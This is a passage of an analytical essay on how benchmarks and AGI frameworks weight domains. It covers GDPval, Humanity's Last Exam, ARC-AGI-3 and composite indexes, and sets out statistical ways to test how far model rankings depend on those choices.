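The exam and memory weightings are invented, but each has a plausible use. The first would suit someone who wants a tutor, and the second would suit someone who wants an assistant to keep track of a client's affairs for months. GPT-5 seems most of the way to AGI under the exam weighting and less than halfway under the memory weighting. Hendrycks and colleagues chose equal weights "to prioritize breadth" and accept that other weightings could be reasonable.

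Some results are the same under any weighting that gives every ability some weight. GPT-5 scores at least as well as the older GPT-4 in all ten abilities and better in seven, so it always ranks higher. A system needs full marks in every ability to reach 100%, so the same systems always count as AGI. The weights affect only how close the other systems are to 100%, which is what people usually quote the score for.

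*A Definition of AGI* divides each ability into narrower parts with their own weights. Planning is worth 1% of the total, the same as keeping a musical beat, and working out what other people believe is worth 2%. The paper's changes to the usual list of abilities matter less than these weights. It splits long-term memory into two abilities and merges two speed abilities into one. Undoing both changes would raise GPT-5's score only from 57% to 58%, assuming each speed ability got the present speed score.

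GPT-5 scored zero for storing new memories, but it is now several generations old, so that score is weak evidence about current systems. It still shows why Hendrycks and colleagues recommend publishing the whole profile of scores. A system that scored 90% overall and zero for memory storage would forget each day's work, and readers could not tell this from the total alone.

*Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (Da Pelo, Donvito and colleagues, 2026) starts from the same taxonomy but arrives at a very different measure. Da Pelo and colleagues wanted to test claims that Centaur works like a human mind. Centaur is a language model further trained on more than ten million human decisions from psychology experiments. One part of the LAPITHS framework scores a system's generality in five domains, giving 1 for covering a domain, 0.5 for partly covering it and 0 otherwise. Quantitative knowledge,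 reasoning, vision and language share half the weight, and sensory and motor ability gets the other half. The score leaves out memory and speed because Da Pelo and colleagues expect another part of the framework to capture them.

Centaur covers three of the four cognitive domains and has no body, so its generality is

0.5 × 3/4 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.375

which they report as 0.37. With equal weights for the five domains, it would be 0.6. No system without senses or limbs can score above 0.5 on this scale, however well it reasons.

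Da Pelo and colleagues justify the large share for sensory and motor ability with evidence that human thinking depends heavily on having a body. Hendrycks and colleagues leave out motor skills and touch because they want to measure the mind and not "the quality of its actuators or sensors". Motor skill is therefore worth up to half the score in one measure and nothing in the other, and the taxonomy both measures use can't be used to decide which is right. Da Pelo and colleagues recalculated Centaur's overall result under other weightings but did not vary the half-and-half split. They also describe Centaur's generality as high, which is odd for a score of 0.37 on a scale that runs to 1.

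*Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), a framework from Google DeepMind, lists eight basic faculties: perception, generation (producing speech, text or actions), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition (knowledge of one's own thinking) and executive functions such as planning. Two more, problem solving and social cognition, combine the others. A tester would give the same tasks to an AI system and to a representative sample of adults who had finished secondary school. The tester would then report the percentage of those people the system beat in each faculty, rather than an overall score.

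Burnell and colleagues describe a system above the human median in all ten faculties as matching at least half of the sample. This is true of each faculty separately, but few people are above the median in all ten. If the faculties were unrelated, only one person in 1,024 would be. If every pair of faculties correlated at 0.5 and scores followed a bell curve, it would be one in 11. Most people therefore fall below the median in at least one faculty, so it would be strange to call a system less than human because it fell below the median in two or three.

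Publishing only a profile also doesn't remove all the weights, because someone still has to combine many memory tasks into one memory score. Burnell and colleagues leave open how to do this.

The two AGI frameworks also disagree about tools. Hendrycks and colleagues call it a "capability contortion" when a model searches the internet because it can't reliably recall a fact, since its strength in search hides its weakness in memory. Burnell and colleagues would test a system with its built-in tools, because outsiders often can't separate the two, and would give human participants the same tools. They admit that a test of memory for historical events then becomes a test of searching. Including the tools better predicts what a user will get, but testing memory separately from search helps more to explain why a system fails.

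DeepMind's framework is so far more a plan than a measure. Burnell and colleagues report large gaps in the available tests of attention, learning, metacognition and social cognition, so a tester using only existing benchmarks would have a much narrower list than the framework's ten faculties.

### Work that people are paid for

OpenAI's GDPval benchmark takes its tasks from jobs. To choose the jobs, Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025) began with the nine sectors that each contribute more than 5% of US gross domestic product (GDP). Within each sector, they chose the mostly digital occupations with the highest total pay. An occupation counted as mostly digital if at least 60% of its tasks were digital, with tasks weighted by relevance, importance and frequency. They used a language model to classify tasks as digital or not.

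This produced 44 occupations. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience wrote tasks based on their own work, and other experts in the same occupation compared unlabeled results from the AI and a professional.

GDPval chooses occupations by total pay, which rises with the number of workers, but then weights them equally. Its public set has 220 tasks, five from each occupation, so each occupation makes up about 2.3% of the set. Müller and Bostrom's survey left it unclear whether to count professions or the people working in them. GDPval counts professions, although the number of workers affects which ones it includes.

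In 2025 the best model, Claude Opus 4.1, did at least as well as the professional on 47.6% of the public tasks. Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, still runs these tasks, but it rates models against one another, so its ratings don't show how often current models do as well as a professional.

GDPval leaves out a good deal of the work in the occupations it covers. It has no manual or physical tasks, although up to 40% of an occupation's tasks can be non-digital. It also excludes tasks that need extensive tacit knowledge, personal information, specialised company software or communication between people. Each prompt contains the full context, whereas in many jobs much of the difficulty is finding out what the problem is. When Patwardhan and colleagues removed some of the context in a separate experiment, the model did worse.

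*Joules-to-GDP* (2026), a study of how much economic value AI produces per unit of energy, adds 83 tasks, called GDPWorks, to those in GDPval. The new tasks cover 36 occupations that GDPval lacks, including purchasing managers and environmental scientists. A GDPWorks task would typically take an expert four hours, compared with 2.3 hours for a GDPval task. Together the two sets cover 80 occupations, but *Joules-to-GDP* warns that GDPWorks is not a GDP-weighted sample.

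*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika et al., 2025) tests AI agents on real freelance projects and counts how often the result is at least as good as a human professional's. In October 2025, the best agent met that standard on 2.5% of projects. At about the same time, the best model reached 47.6% on GDPval, which also uses paid work and compares results with a professional's. The systems and graders differed, but that is unlikely to explain a nineteenfold gap. Most of it probably comes from the choice of projects and how much of the work each one includes, so a rule to "use economically valuable work" still leaves benchmark designers with very different tests to choose from.

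Scores on the Remote Labor Index have risen quickly since then. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* reports a score of 41.3% for Fable 5.2 in November 2026, up from 17.9% for its predecessor, Fable 5.1. Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra both score about 21%.

An employer deciding whether to buy an AI system has good reason to prefer tests like these, but it is less clear that the tests measure intelligence. Hendrycks and colleagues point out that the iPhone has generated billions of dollars without being generally intelligent. Wage data also leave out unpaid work such as raising one's own child, though paid childcare might count.

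### Questions that experts find hard

For *Humanity's Last Exam*, Phan and colleagues (2025) asked specialists for questions at the edge of their fields and kept only those that leading AI models got wrong. The exam has 2,500 questions in more than a hundred subjects. About 41% of the questions are in mathematics. That share resulted from what people submitted and what the models failed, not from a decision about how much weight mathematics should have.

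Choosing questions because some models get them wrong can distort comparisons between models. Suppose two models each answer 60 out of 100 questions correctly, and 36 of these are the same questions. If an examiner drops every question that the first model answered correctly, 40 remain. The first model now scores zero and the second scores 24 out of 40, or 60%, although both scored 60% on the full set. The effect on later models is less direct, but the mixture of subjects still reflects what models from around the end of 2024 got wrong.

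The best score in the original HLE paper was about 8%. Anthropic now reports 74.2% for Fable 5.2, 67.7% for Opus 5.5 and 57.2% for GPT-6 Astra, all with tools. A newer version, HLE-Diamond, has 1,000 questions, half testing reasoning and half testing knowledge, so its makers chose at least one of the weights deliberately. Artificial Analysis runs it without tools, so its results aren't comparable with Anthropic's.

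The exam only includes questions whose answers a grader can check quickly. That excludes long projects, persuasion and anything that involves reacting to another person. It also affects mathematics, because a model can give the right final number without having a proof.

### Tasks that nobody has practised

The AI researcher François Chollet objects to measuring skill at all, because developers can "buy" it with enough training data. In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), he defines intelligence as "skill-acquisition efficiency over a scope of tasks", taking into account what the system knew beforehand, how much experience it needed and how far it had to generalise. His full formula averages over tasks and over possible courses of training. In simplified form, a task that the system learns to do well enough contributes

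ω × G / (P + E)

- G is the generalisation difficulty, meaning how far the task differs from what the system has already met.
- P is the relevant prior knowledge that the system started with.
- E is the relevant new experience that it needed.
- ω is the value that the tester places on being able to do the task.

Suppose a program reaches a certain chess rating after ten million practice games and a person reaches the same rating after a thousand. If they started with the same knowledge, the person gets much more credit because they needed far less practice. A measure of skill alone would rate them equally.

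This definition changes what a tester measures within each domain, but someone still has to choose the domains by fixing the scope of tasks and the values of ω. Chollet's ARC-AGI tests use humans as the reference for that choice. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Series* explains that the tasks require only "core knowledge", meaning ideas people are born with or pick up very early, such as objects and counting. The tests exclude written English because it would favour people who know English and machines that have read a lot of it. *A Definition of AGI*, by contrast, gives 20% of its weight to general knowledge and to reading and writing.

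The tests also follow the principle "Easy for Humans, Hard for AI". Like the filter for Humanity's Last Exam, this principle selects tasks that existing AI does badly. That is a reasonable way to find out what machines still lack, but AI's low scores when such a test comes out partly result from how the designers chose the tasks.

ARC-AGI-3, the latest version, consists of turn-based games without instructions. Players discover the rules and the goal by trying things, and they score higher if they use fewer actions. About 500 members of the public set the human standard. When the test came out in March 2026, ARC Prize (2026) reported scores of 100% for humans and 0.26% for frontier AI. Later scores are in ARC Prize's *Results*.

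| Date in 2026 | System | ARC-AGI-3 score |
|---|---|---|
| 25 March | Frontier AI at launch | 0.26% |
| 9 July | GPT-5.6 | 7.78% |
| 24 July | Claude Opus 5 | 30.16% |
| 2 September | GPT-6 | 99.95% |
| 17 November | GPT-6.2 | 100.00% |

The software around a model, called a harness, can affect the result as much as the model does. In ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, Astra's best score was 62.7% with a standard harness, which lets a model carry forward only the notes it writes. With a harness that also preserves its hidden reasoning between moves, Astra reached 99.9%. ARC Prize thinks a future AGI should be able to solve the benchmark's games with the standard harness, though people also keep their train of thought from one move to the next.

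With the more helpful harness, Astra used fewer actions than the median successful player on 96% of levels. Before the launch, ARC Prize had expected that people would still need fewer actions than AI even after AI could finish the games. Astra's result is therefore strong evidence that it can learn unfamiliar rules quickly.

The number of actions a model takes in these games is weaker evidence about intelligence as Chollet defines it, because it measures only experience inside the game, and most of what a model has learned comes from earlier training. Restricting the games to core knowledge limits how much that training can help, but a developer could still train a model on thousands of similar games. To apply Chollet's formula properly, a tester would have to estimate P, the prior knowledge, for a model that has read a large part of the internet and for a person who has lived for thirty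 years, and nobody has a good way to do that.

ARC Prize doesn't regard a perfect score as proof of AGI. Its games have fixed mechanics, definite goals and no randomness.

### A composite and its hidden weights

Artificial Analysis combines several of these rules in its Intelligence Index. Version 5.0.1 has four categories with equal weight and nine tests with unequal weights.

| Category | Test | Weight |
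|---|---|---|
| Knowledge work, 25% | AA-Briefcase: business projects with many files | 15% |
| | AutomationBench-AA: tasks across several office apps | 5% |
| | GDP.pdf: questions about long professional documents | 5% |
| Coding, 25% | FrontierCode 2.0: changes to open-source software | 15% |
| | Terminal-Bench 4.0: work at a computer's command line | 10% |
| Science, 25% | Terminal-Bench-Science: scientific work at the command line | 15% |
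| | CritPt: hard scientific problems | 10% |
| General, 25% | AA-Omniscience: factual questions | 15% |
| | HLE-Diamond | 10% |

Coding officially counts for a quarter of the index, but tests that involve it make up 55%. Besides the two coding tests, these include the scientific tasks, which models do at the command line, and AA-Briefcase, where they work by running code. A model that is poor at programming could therefore lose marks in business and science even if it understands both.

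The choice of units also changes weights in the index. Artificial Analysis converts AA-Briefcase's Elo rating to a score by subtracting 500 and dividing by 2,000. In Anthropic's table, Opus 5.5 has a rating of 1,800 and Fable 5.2 has 1,785, which gives Opus 5.5 an advantage of about 0.1 points in the index. Dividing by 1,000 would double that advantage. Fable 5.2, however, meets more of the individual grading criteria, 66.1% against 61.2%. If the index used that percentage with the same 15% weight, AA-Briefcase would instead give Fable 5.2 an advantage of about 0.7 points.

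The index's list of tests changes often. VentureBeat reports that version 4.0 dropped three well-known tests, including AIME 2025, a mathematics contest. In June, Artificial Analysis (2026) announced that version 4.1 gave more weight to agentic tasks, in which a model works through many steps with tools. That version included a form of GDPval, which has since been removed. The index also no longer has a separate mathematics test, though mathematics still comes up in HLE-Diamond and in some of the science questions.

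Once all the good models score near 100% on a test, it no longer helps buyers compare them, so it makes sense to replace it for that purpose. But replacing tests makes the index a worse measure of how general AI has become, because the domains that AI has mastered tend to be dropped. A model could improve enormously between two versions of the index and still get a lower score.

### The same models under different rules

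Fable 5.2 and GPT-6 Astra have results on three of the measures.

| Measure | Fable 5.2 | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Remote Labor Index | 41.3% | 20.8% |
| Humanity's Last Exam, with tools | 74.2% | 57.2% |
| ARC-AGI-3 | 97.7% | 99.9% |

Neither model scores higher on every test, but their ranking doesn't depend much on the weights. Astra leads only if ARC-AGI-3 gets more than 89% of the weight, with the Remote Labor Index and Humanity's Last Exam sharing the rest. Both models score so close to the top of ARC-AGI-3 that it hardly separates them, whatever its official weight.

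The rules differ much more in how good they make each model look. The ARC-AGI-3 result suggests that Astra has almost nothing left to learn, and OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports 98% on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of extremely hard math problems. Yet Astra matched the quality of a professional's work in only about a fifth of the freelance projects. Someone who knew only the first two results would expect it to do far better as a freelancer.

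The percentages also reflect different human standards. On ARC-AGI-3, a score near 100% means learning a game about as efficiently as an ordinary person. On the Remote Labor Index, 41.3% means Fable 5.2 did worse than a professional on most projects. Probably no single person could get 74.2% on Humanity's Last Exam, which covers over a hundred specialist subjects. An average of the three scores would mix these standards.

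Developers choose which of these results to show. OpenAI highlights FrontierMath and ARC-AGI-3 in its announcement. Anthropic's table has neither, and begins with coding, where Fable 5.2 leads. Both companies may have good reasons for their selections, but a reader who sees only one selection is seeing domains that a competitor would have chosen differently.

### Why smuggling and counterterrorism are missing

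Of the four example domains, only mathematics has a secure place in these measures.

| Measure | Chess | Mathematics | Smuggling and counterterrorism |
|---|---|---|---|
| *A Definition of AGI* | No | 10%, from arithmetic to calculus | Only general skills such as planning |
| DeepMind's framework | No | Part of reasoning and problem solving | Deception, persuasion and negotiation |
| GDPval and Remote Labor Index | No | Only as part of a job | No |
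| Humanity's Last Exam | A few questions at most | About 41% | Factual questions at most |
| ARC-AGI-3 | Unfamiliar games instead | No | No |
| Artificial Analysis index | No | Only inside other tests | No |

Chess is missing partly because it fits each rule for choosing domains poorly, though it would be easy to add and score. It is too specialised for a list of broad abilities, very few people earn a living from it, and it is too widely practised to serve as a test of learning something new.

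Smuggling and counterterrorism are absent for other reasons, which differ by measure. GDPval uses official economic statistics, which don't include drug smugglers' income. A counterterrorism officer's work depends on informants, personal information and years of local experience, all of which Patwardhan and colleagues exclude. It is absent for that reason even though it is legal, paid work and some of the experts who wrote GDPval's tasks had worked for the US Departments of Defense and Justice. The taxonomies come from research on tasks that people can do alone in a quiet room. Humanity's Last Exam needs answers that can be checked, and the result of a secret operation may never become public.

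One ARC-AGI-3 game is a maze with guards and moving patrols, which sounds a little like smuggling. Astra wrote separate programs to navigate, handle combat and predict the patrols. But the game is deterministic, so the guards can't become suspicious, change their habits after an escape or take a bribe.

DeepMind's framework comes closest in principle. Under social cognition, Burnell and colleagues include deception, defined as misleading others by hiding or disguising intentions or actions, and they note that deception and persuasion could each be "considered a harmful capability depending on the context". A smuggler and an undercover officer both need to deceive, so a measure that left deception out would underrate both. However, social cognition is one of the faculties with few good tests, and developers may not want to publish a deception test that others could use to train a system to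 deceive better. The framework also separates what a system tends to do from what it can do.

Cybersecurity is probably the nearest domain that developers do test regularly, because attackers have to find weaknesses that someone else has tried to remove. Even there, the results are hard to compare. Fable 5.2 has safeguards that pass many cybersecurity requests to less capable models, so Anthropic reports scores for Mythos 5.2 instead, on which security teams can apply for stronger capabilities. Mythos 5.2 scored 76.3% on CyScenarioBench and OpenAI's GPT-6 Cyber scored 61%, but each laboratory's score comes from a different set of tasks.

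## Ways to check how much a result depends on the domains chosen

A published ranking usually comes from one list of domains and one set of weights. Testers can often find out with little extra work whether other choices would change the ranking, because several of the checks need only scores they already have.

### Changing the weights and leaving out domains

Hernández-Orallo (2018), in *I.G*, gives an example of two agents with the same average score on five tasks. One does fairly well on all five, and the other gets full marks on four and zero on the fifth.

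| Agent | Task 1 | Task 2 | Task 3 | Task 4 | Task 5 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steady | 85% | 75% | 80% | 85% | 75% | 80% |
| Uneven | 100% | 100% | 0% | 100% | 100% | 80% |

The simplest check is to vary the weight of one task and see where the ranking changes. If task 3 gets a share w of the weight and the other four split the rest equally, the steady agent always scores 80% and the uneven agent scores 100(1 − w)%. The uneven agent therefore leads when w is below 20% and falls behind when w is higher. If testers publish this threshold, readers can apply their own view of how much task 3 matters.

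The threshold also depends on the units of the scores, since stretching the scale of task 3 would change the threshold even if the agents stayed the same.

If several weights are in doubt, the tester can draw weightings at random and count how often each agent leads. When every way of dividing the weight among the five tasks is equally likely, the uneven agent leads in about 59% of them. Adding an exact copy of task 3 cuts that to about 26%, because the uneven agent now fails two tasks out of six. Whether a system "wins under most weightings" therefore depends on the list of tasks too.

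Another check is to leave out one domain at a time and recalculate the averages. If the tester drops task 1, 2, 4 or 5, the steady agent leads with an average of about 79% or 81%, against 75%. Without task 3 it loses by 80% to 100%, so the result evidently depends on that one task. Minds A and B in the opening example also swap ranks if the tester drops either of the practical domains.

Dropping one domain at a time can fail to show that a result depends on two domains that are nearly the same. Suppose one mind scores 95 in chess, 95 in fast chess and 50 in each of three other domains, while a second scores 60 in all five. The first has the higher average, 68 to 60, and it still leads if the tester drops either form of chess. If the tester drops both, it trails 50 to 60. It is therefore worth leaving out groups of related domains as well as single ones.

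### How many domains are enough

*Generalizability theory* estimates how well a result would hold up in untested domains of the same kind, which reweighting and leaving out domains can't do. The psychologist Lee Cronbach and two colleagues introduced it in 1963. It works by splitting the variation in scores into parts with different causes.

Suppose a tester tests many minds on the same set of domains. The minds' overall levels have a variance of 4, where variance is the average squared distance from the mean. Each mind also does better in some domains and worse in others than expected from its overall level and the domain's difficulty. These differences have a variance of 16, which includes measurement error unless the tester repeats each test.

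When a score is an average over n domains, the departures partly cancel and their variance shrinks to 16/n. The *reliability* of the average is the share of its variance that comes from real differences in overall level:

reliability = 4 / (4 + 16/n)

It is also the expected correlation between averages from two separate random samples of n domains. If scores follow a bell curve, this correlation determines the chance that the two samples would rank a randomly chosen pair of minds in opposite orders.

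| Domains | Reliability | Chance of opposite orders |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 | 44% |
| 4 | 0.5 | 33% |
| 16 | 0.8 | 20% |
| 36 | 0.9 | 14% |

With these variances, a four-domain test leaves the comparison uncertain for one in three pairs of minds. Going from 16 to 36 domains more than doubles the work but removes less than a third of the remaining disagreements.

A tester has to estimate the two variances from data. If each mind takes ten tests, the variance of the minds' averages will be about 4 + 16/10, or 5.6. The tester measures the 5.6 and the 16 directly, then subtracts 16/10 from 5.6 to get 4.

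More domains are necessary if the score will be interpreted on its own, such as when a regulator checks whether a system passes a 70% threshold. The difficulty of the domains then matters too, because an easy sample would help every system pass. If domain difficulty has a variance of 20, the formula becomes 4/(4 + 36/n), and 36 domains give only 0.8.

All of this holds only if the tester samples the domains at random from a defined pool. A tester who samples 36 board games might get a reliability of 0.9, but only for measuring skill at board games. OpenAI chose the 44 occupations in GDPval because they had high total pay, so the formula can't show how well the results would carry over to other occupations. A set of popular benchmarks is even harder to treat as a sample, since nobody has defined the pool it comes from.

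Reliability also depends on which minds are tested. If the tester adds some very weak systems and some very strong ones, the variance between minds might rise from 4 to 36. The same four domains would then have a reliability of 36/(36 + 4), or 0.9, although they would be no better at separating two systems of similar ability. A developer could widen the range of systems in this way to make a short test look dependable.

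### One factor or several in language models

Factor analysis, the method used to identify g in humans, can show whether AI systems that score high in one domain also tend to score high in the others. If they do, moderate changes to the list of domains shouldn't affect the systems' ranking much.

In an early study, *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities*, Burnell, Hao and colleagues (2023) analysed the results of 29 language models on 27 tasks. They found three underlying abilities, or factors, which they called comprehension, language modelling (predicting the next piece of a text) and reasoning. Together the three factors accounted for 82% of the variance. Models trained to follow instructions tended to be better at reasoning and worse at language modelling, which suggests that training can improve one ability at the expense of another. However, 29 models are very few for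 an analysis of 27 tasks, and the three factors fitted the data rather poorly by the usual standards.

In a much larger 2024 study, *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*, Ilić and Gignac started with 3,862 models from a public website and removed near-duplicates until 591 were left. They expected 12 tests to divide into four abilities from the Cattell–Horn–Carroll list, but that grouping didn't work. Instead, they found a general factor that accounted for 65.6% of the variance, plus a weaker one for knowledge and reading. The average correlation between tests was 0.73, compared with 0.45 to 0.50 for people.

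Ilić and Gignac suggest reasons the figure might be so high. Many of their tests had hundreds or thousands of questions, which reduces measurement error, and none tested spatial ability. With only the six shortest tests, the average correlation fell to 0.63. They also accept that the narrow selection may have inflated the general factor. This seems likely, since nine of the 12 tests came from MMLU, a single collection of multiple-choice questions.

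Later analyses mostly agree that one factor dominates. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* used principal component analysis, which finds the weighted sum of scores that captures the most variation among models, then the next most, and so on. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) analysed data from Artificial Analysis, and Krakauer's *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) used published scores for models from six developers.

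| Analysis | Year | Models | Tests | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Burnell and colleagues | 2023 | 29 | 27 | Three factors: 33%, 31% and 17% |
| Ilić and Gignac | 2024 | 591 | 12 | General factor: 65.6% |
| Epoch AI | 2025 | Those with at least 8 scores | Up to 39 | First component: about half |
| *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation* | 2026 | 156 | 10 | One factor: 75% |
| Krakauer | 2026 | 19 | 5 | First component: 90% |

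The percentages aren't directly comparable, partly because the models and statistical methods differ and partly because the first component takes a larger share of the variance when there are fewer tests. If every pair of k tests correlates at r, that share is (1 + (k − 1)r)/k. With r = 0.5, it is 60% for five tests and 51% for 39.

The number of factors also depends on the analyst's choices. *From Benchmarks to Skills* (2025) extracted eight skills from benchmark data using a method that keeps the factors uncorrelated, so a general factor had little chance to appear. The *ADELE technical blog* attributes the conflicting results partly to sets of tests that don't cover the relevant range of abilities.

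Epoch AI's second component is small and only borderline significant, but easy to interpret. Models that score high on it are good at operating computers and bad at vision and advanced mathematics. The top five were all versions of Anthropic's Claude, and GPT-5 was at the opposite end. A test that gave more weight to computer use would therefore have favoured Anthropic's models.

Another way to look for separate abilities is to compare correlations within and between subjects. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2026) explains that if one mathematics test correlates no better with other mathematics tests than with history trivia, there is no evidence of a specific mathematical ability. Across 17 benchmarks, Epoch AI found a median rank correlation of 0.79 between tests in the same category and 0.68 between tests in different ones, a small difference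 in the direction expected if the categories measure separate abilities.

### Why models aren't independent cases

Factor analysis was developed for people, who are born and brought up separately. Language models share training data and designs, are often built from the same earlier models, and newer models do better than older ones at nearly everything.

Improvement over time alone can produce a large correlation between unrelated abilities. Suppose that in each of five years, the typical model gains 10 points in chess and 10 in mathematics, while models released in the same year vary around that level with a variance of 9 in each subject. Within a year, a model's chess score doesn't help predict its mathematics score. But across all five years, the yearly gains add 200 to the variance in each subject, so the scores correlate at 200/209, or about 0.96. Epoch AI makes the same point about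 its own correlations, which are higher for benchmarks whose results span many years.

Krakauer tried to correct for release date by subtracting the improvement it would predict for each model. The first component's share of the variance fell from 90% to 77%, so release date explains some of the general factor but probably not most of it. When he left out one model at a time, the component's weights hardly changed, although DeepSeek V3 had much more influence than most models. On four of the benchmarks, the share was 92% among models released in the year to March 2024 and 64% among those released from September 2024 onwards. This could mean that newer models are more specialised, but the 64% figure comes from only four models, and Krakauer treats it as provisional.

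Models with shared ancestry provide less information than the same number of unrelated models. Suppose 600 models belong to 60 families of ten, and scores within a family correlate at 0.9. For estimating an average, they are as informative as 600/(1 + 9 × 0.9), or about 66, unrelated models. Ilić and Gignac got very similar results from less strict selections of 1,599 and 2,415 models, so near-copies probably didn't cause the general factor they found. But they judged similarity mainly from the models' scores, names and sizes, which don't show whether two models learned from the same text.

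Model size is another common influence. Kearns argues that a general factor in language models is largely a stand-in for their number of parameters, the adjustable values inside a network, and proposes a statistical model that separates size from ability. Kearns reports that this removes the dominant factor and predicts results on unfamiliar benchmarks better than an earlier method. Calling the factor a stand-in for size seems too strong for the 591 models, where the correlation between the two was 0.54, which means size explains about 30% of the variation in the factor.

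Companies also choose which models to release, and they train for benchmarks they know customers will look at. Both practices make a general factor hard to interpret. Epoch AI describes two possibilities. In a "deep" world, one underlying ability improves performance everywhere. In a "contingent" world, each ability takes separate work, and scores rise together because developers work on all of them at once.

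In the deep world, a good result on the usual benchmarks would carry over to domains that nobody has tested, while in the contingent world it would carry over only to those that developers have worked on. Existing benchmark scores look much the same either way. Language models were weak at chess while they were doing well in mathematics contests, which is some evidence for the contingent view. A chess engine would be stronger evidence that a system can be strong in one domain and weak in others, but these samples don't include engines, so the correlations don't show how to compare one with a language model.

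### Weights that ignore duplicated tasks

*Re-evaluating Evaluation* (Balduzzi, Tuyls and colleagues, 2018) proposed a method of averaging that isn't affected by copies of a task. Suppose agent D scores 90 in chess and 30 in smuggling, while agent E scores 40 and 60. D has the higher ordinary average, 60 to 50. If a tester adds a second smuggling test with the same results, E leads about 53 to 50.

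*Nash averaging* prevents this by treating evaluation as a game. One player chooses agents to maximize the score, and the other chooses tasks to minimize it. Both can mix their choices in any proportions. At equilibrium, neither player can do better by changing only their own mixture, and the proportions in the task mixture become the task weights. If there are several equilibria, the method uses the one that spreads the weights most evenly.

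In the example, the equilibrium gives chess 37.5% of the weight and smuggling 62.5%. D scores 0.375 × 90 + 0.625 × 30 = 52.5, and E also scores 52.5. If the smuggling test is duplicated, each copy gets 31.25% and the scores stay the same. *Deviation Ratings* (2025) explains that this property is attractive in practice because testers can include all their tasks without first removing those that overlap.

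Balduzzi and colleagues applied Nash averaging to 20 agents that had played 54 Atari video games, including a human and an agent that pressed buttons at random. Programs had reached better-than-human averages on these games, but the human tied for first place under Nash averaging. Balduzzi and colleagues concluded that the collection contained too many games that suited the programs.

The result does show that the human had strengths that a plain average hid. But the tie means little, because all agents with any weight at equilibrium have the same score, as D and E do. The method is also harsh, since the player choosing tasks always looks for weaknesses. If the tester added a task on which D and E both scored 10, that task would get all the weight, and both agents would score 10 overall.

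Balduzzi and colleagues acknowledge that the weights depend on which agents take part. If every current agent did equally well at smuggling and at planning deliveries, the method would treat the two as one task, even if a future agent could do only one of them. A small change in the results can also change the weights sharply. *Evaluating Agents using Social Choice Theory* (2023) adds that the final scores may rest on just a few tasks, even with plenty of data, and that a tester has no way to give an important task more weight. A customs service that cares ten times as much about smuggling as about chess could not reflect that in the weights. The method is more useful for finding overlapping tasks than for deciding which tasks matter.

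### Diverse benchmarks have less stable rankings

*Inherent Trade-Offs between Diversity and Stability in Multi-Task Benchmarks* (Zhang and Hardt, 2024) compares a benchmark to an election in which the tasks are voters and the models are candidates. Some benchmarks average each model's scores across tasks, and others average its ranks. Averaging ranks avoids the problem of combining scores in different units but has another weakness.

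Suppose model F beats model G on three of five tasks and loses on the other two. F's average place is 1.4 and G's is 1.6, so F ranks first. The tester then adds a weaker model, H.

| | Tasks 1–3 | Tasks 4–5 | Average place |
|---|---|---|---|
| F | 1st | 3rd | 1.8 |
| G | 2nd | 1st | 1.6 |
| H | 3rd | 2nd | 2.6 |

G is now first, although neither F nor G has changed and H comes last overall. The economist Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951 that any rule for combining rankings of three or more candidates can produce this kind of effect, unless it lets a single voter decide everything or ignores unanimous preferences.

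Adding a model could change the order of F and G because the tasks disagreed about them. If F had beaten G on all five tasks, no additional model could have put G ahead. Zhang and Hardt tested seven benchmarks that average scores and eleven that combine rankings. They measured how much each benchmark's tasks disagree about the order of models, which they call diversity, and how much the overall ranking is affected by changes that shouldn't matter. The more diverse benchmarks were more sensitive to these changes. Social Foundations of Computation's *BenchBench* (2024), a software package for running these checks, gives adding weak models and changing the metric as examples.

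A stable ranking is not by itself a reason to prefer a narrow benchmark. Twenty versions of a chess test would give a very stable ranking because they would all measure nearly the same thing. A broad measure of general intelligence has to include tasks that rank models differently, so small gaps in its overall ranking are less reliable. To check how stable the ranking is, the tester can add and remove a few weak models and report which positions change.

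### Rating tasks by what they demand

Two tests with the same name can require different abilities. One mathematics test might mostly require remembering theorems, and another long chains of reasoning. Zhou and colleagues (2025) deal with this by rating how much of each ability a task requires and using the ratings to predict which tasks a system can do.

Suppose raters score tasks from 0 to 5 on how much knowledge, reasoning and understanding of people each task requires. A system usually succeeds at tasks up to level 4 in knowledge and reasoning, but only up to level 2 in understanding people. It should manage a customs form rated 3, 1 and 1, but not an informant interview rated 2, 2 and 4. A tester who had ratings for a different list of tasks could estimate the system's score on that list before running the system on it.

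Researchers can check such ratings by estimating a system's abilities without using one domain and then predicting its results there. If the predictions are no better than guesses from its overall average, the ratings have left out something important. Predictions would probably fail for smuggling, where success also depends on money and trusted contacts, which aren't abilities. Someone also has to choose the list of abilities, so the method moves part of the choice of domains to an earlier stage.

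Measuring the complexity of a domain requires fewer judgments of this kind. In *Measuring the Complexity of Domains Used to Evaluate AI Systems*, Pereyda and Holder (2021) tested a neural-network measure of complexity on four collections of images and the pole-balancing task. They later used the same measure in their AIQ. By this measure, sorting images into 100 classes was the most complex task and pole balancing the least. This agreed with a separate estimate based on how unpredictable the images were.

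A tester could use such a measure to see whether a system's lead comes only from simple domains, but there is little evidence that the measure works. Pereyda and Holder turned pole balancing into a picture-sorting task so that they could treat it like the other four domains, which makes all five rather alike. Their ranking also matches what anyone would have guessed, so it doesn't show that the measure works for domains whose complexity is in dispute, such as chess and smuggling.

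### Measuring evenness

The two agents in Hernández-Orallo's example have the same average score but different variances. With scores on a scale from 0 to 1, the variance is 0.002 for the steady agent and 0.16 for the uneven one. Low variance isn't always a sign of generality, however, because even a very general mind should do better on easy tasks than on hard ones.

Hernández-Orallo therefore looks at the share of tasks an agent can do at each level of difficulty, h. Adding up these shares over all levels gives the agent's *capability*, ψ. Multiplying each share by its difficulty and then adding up the results gives a second total, m, which is larger when the successes include harder tasks. The *spread* is √(2m − ψ²), and *generality* is 1 divided by the spread.

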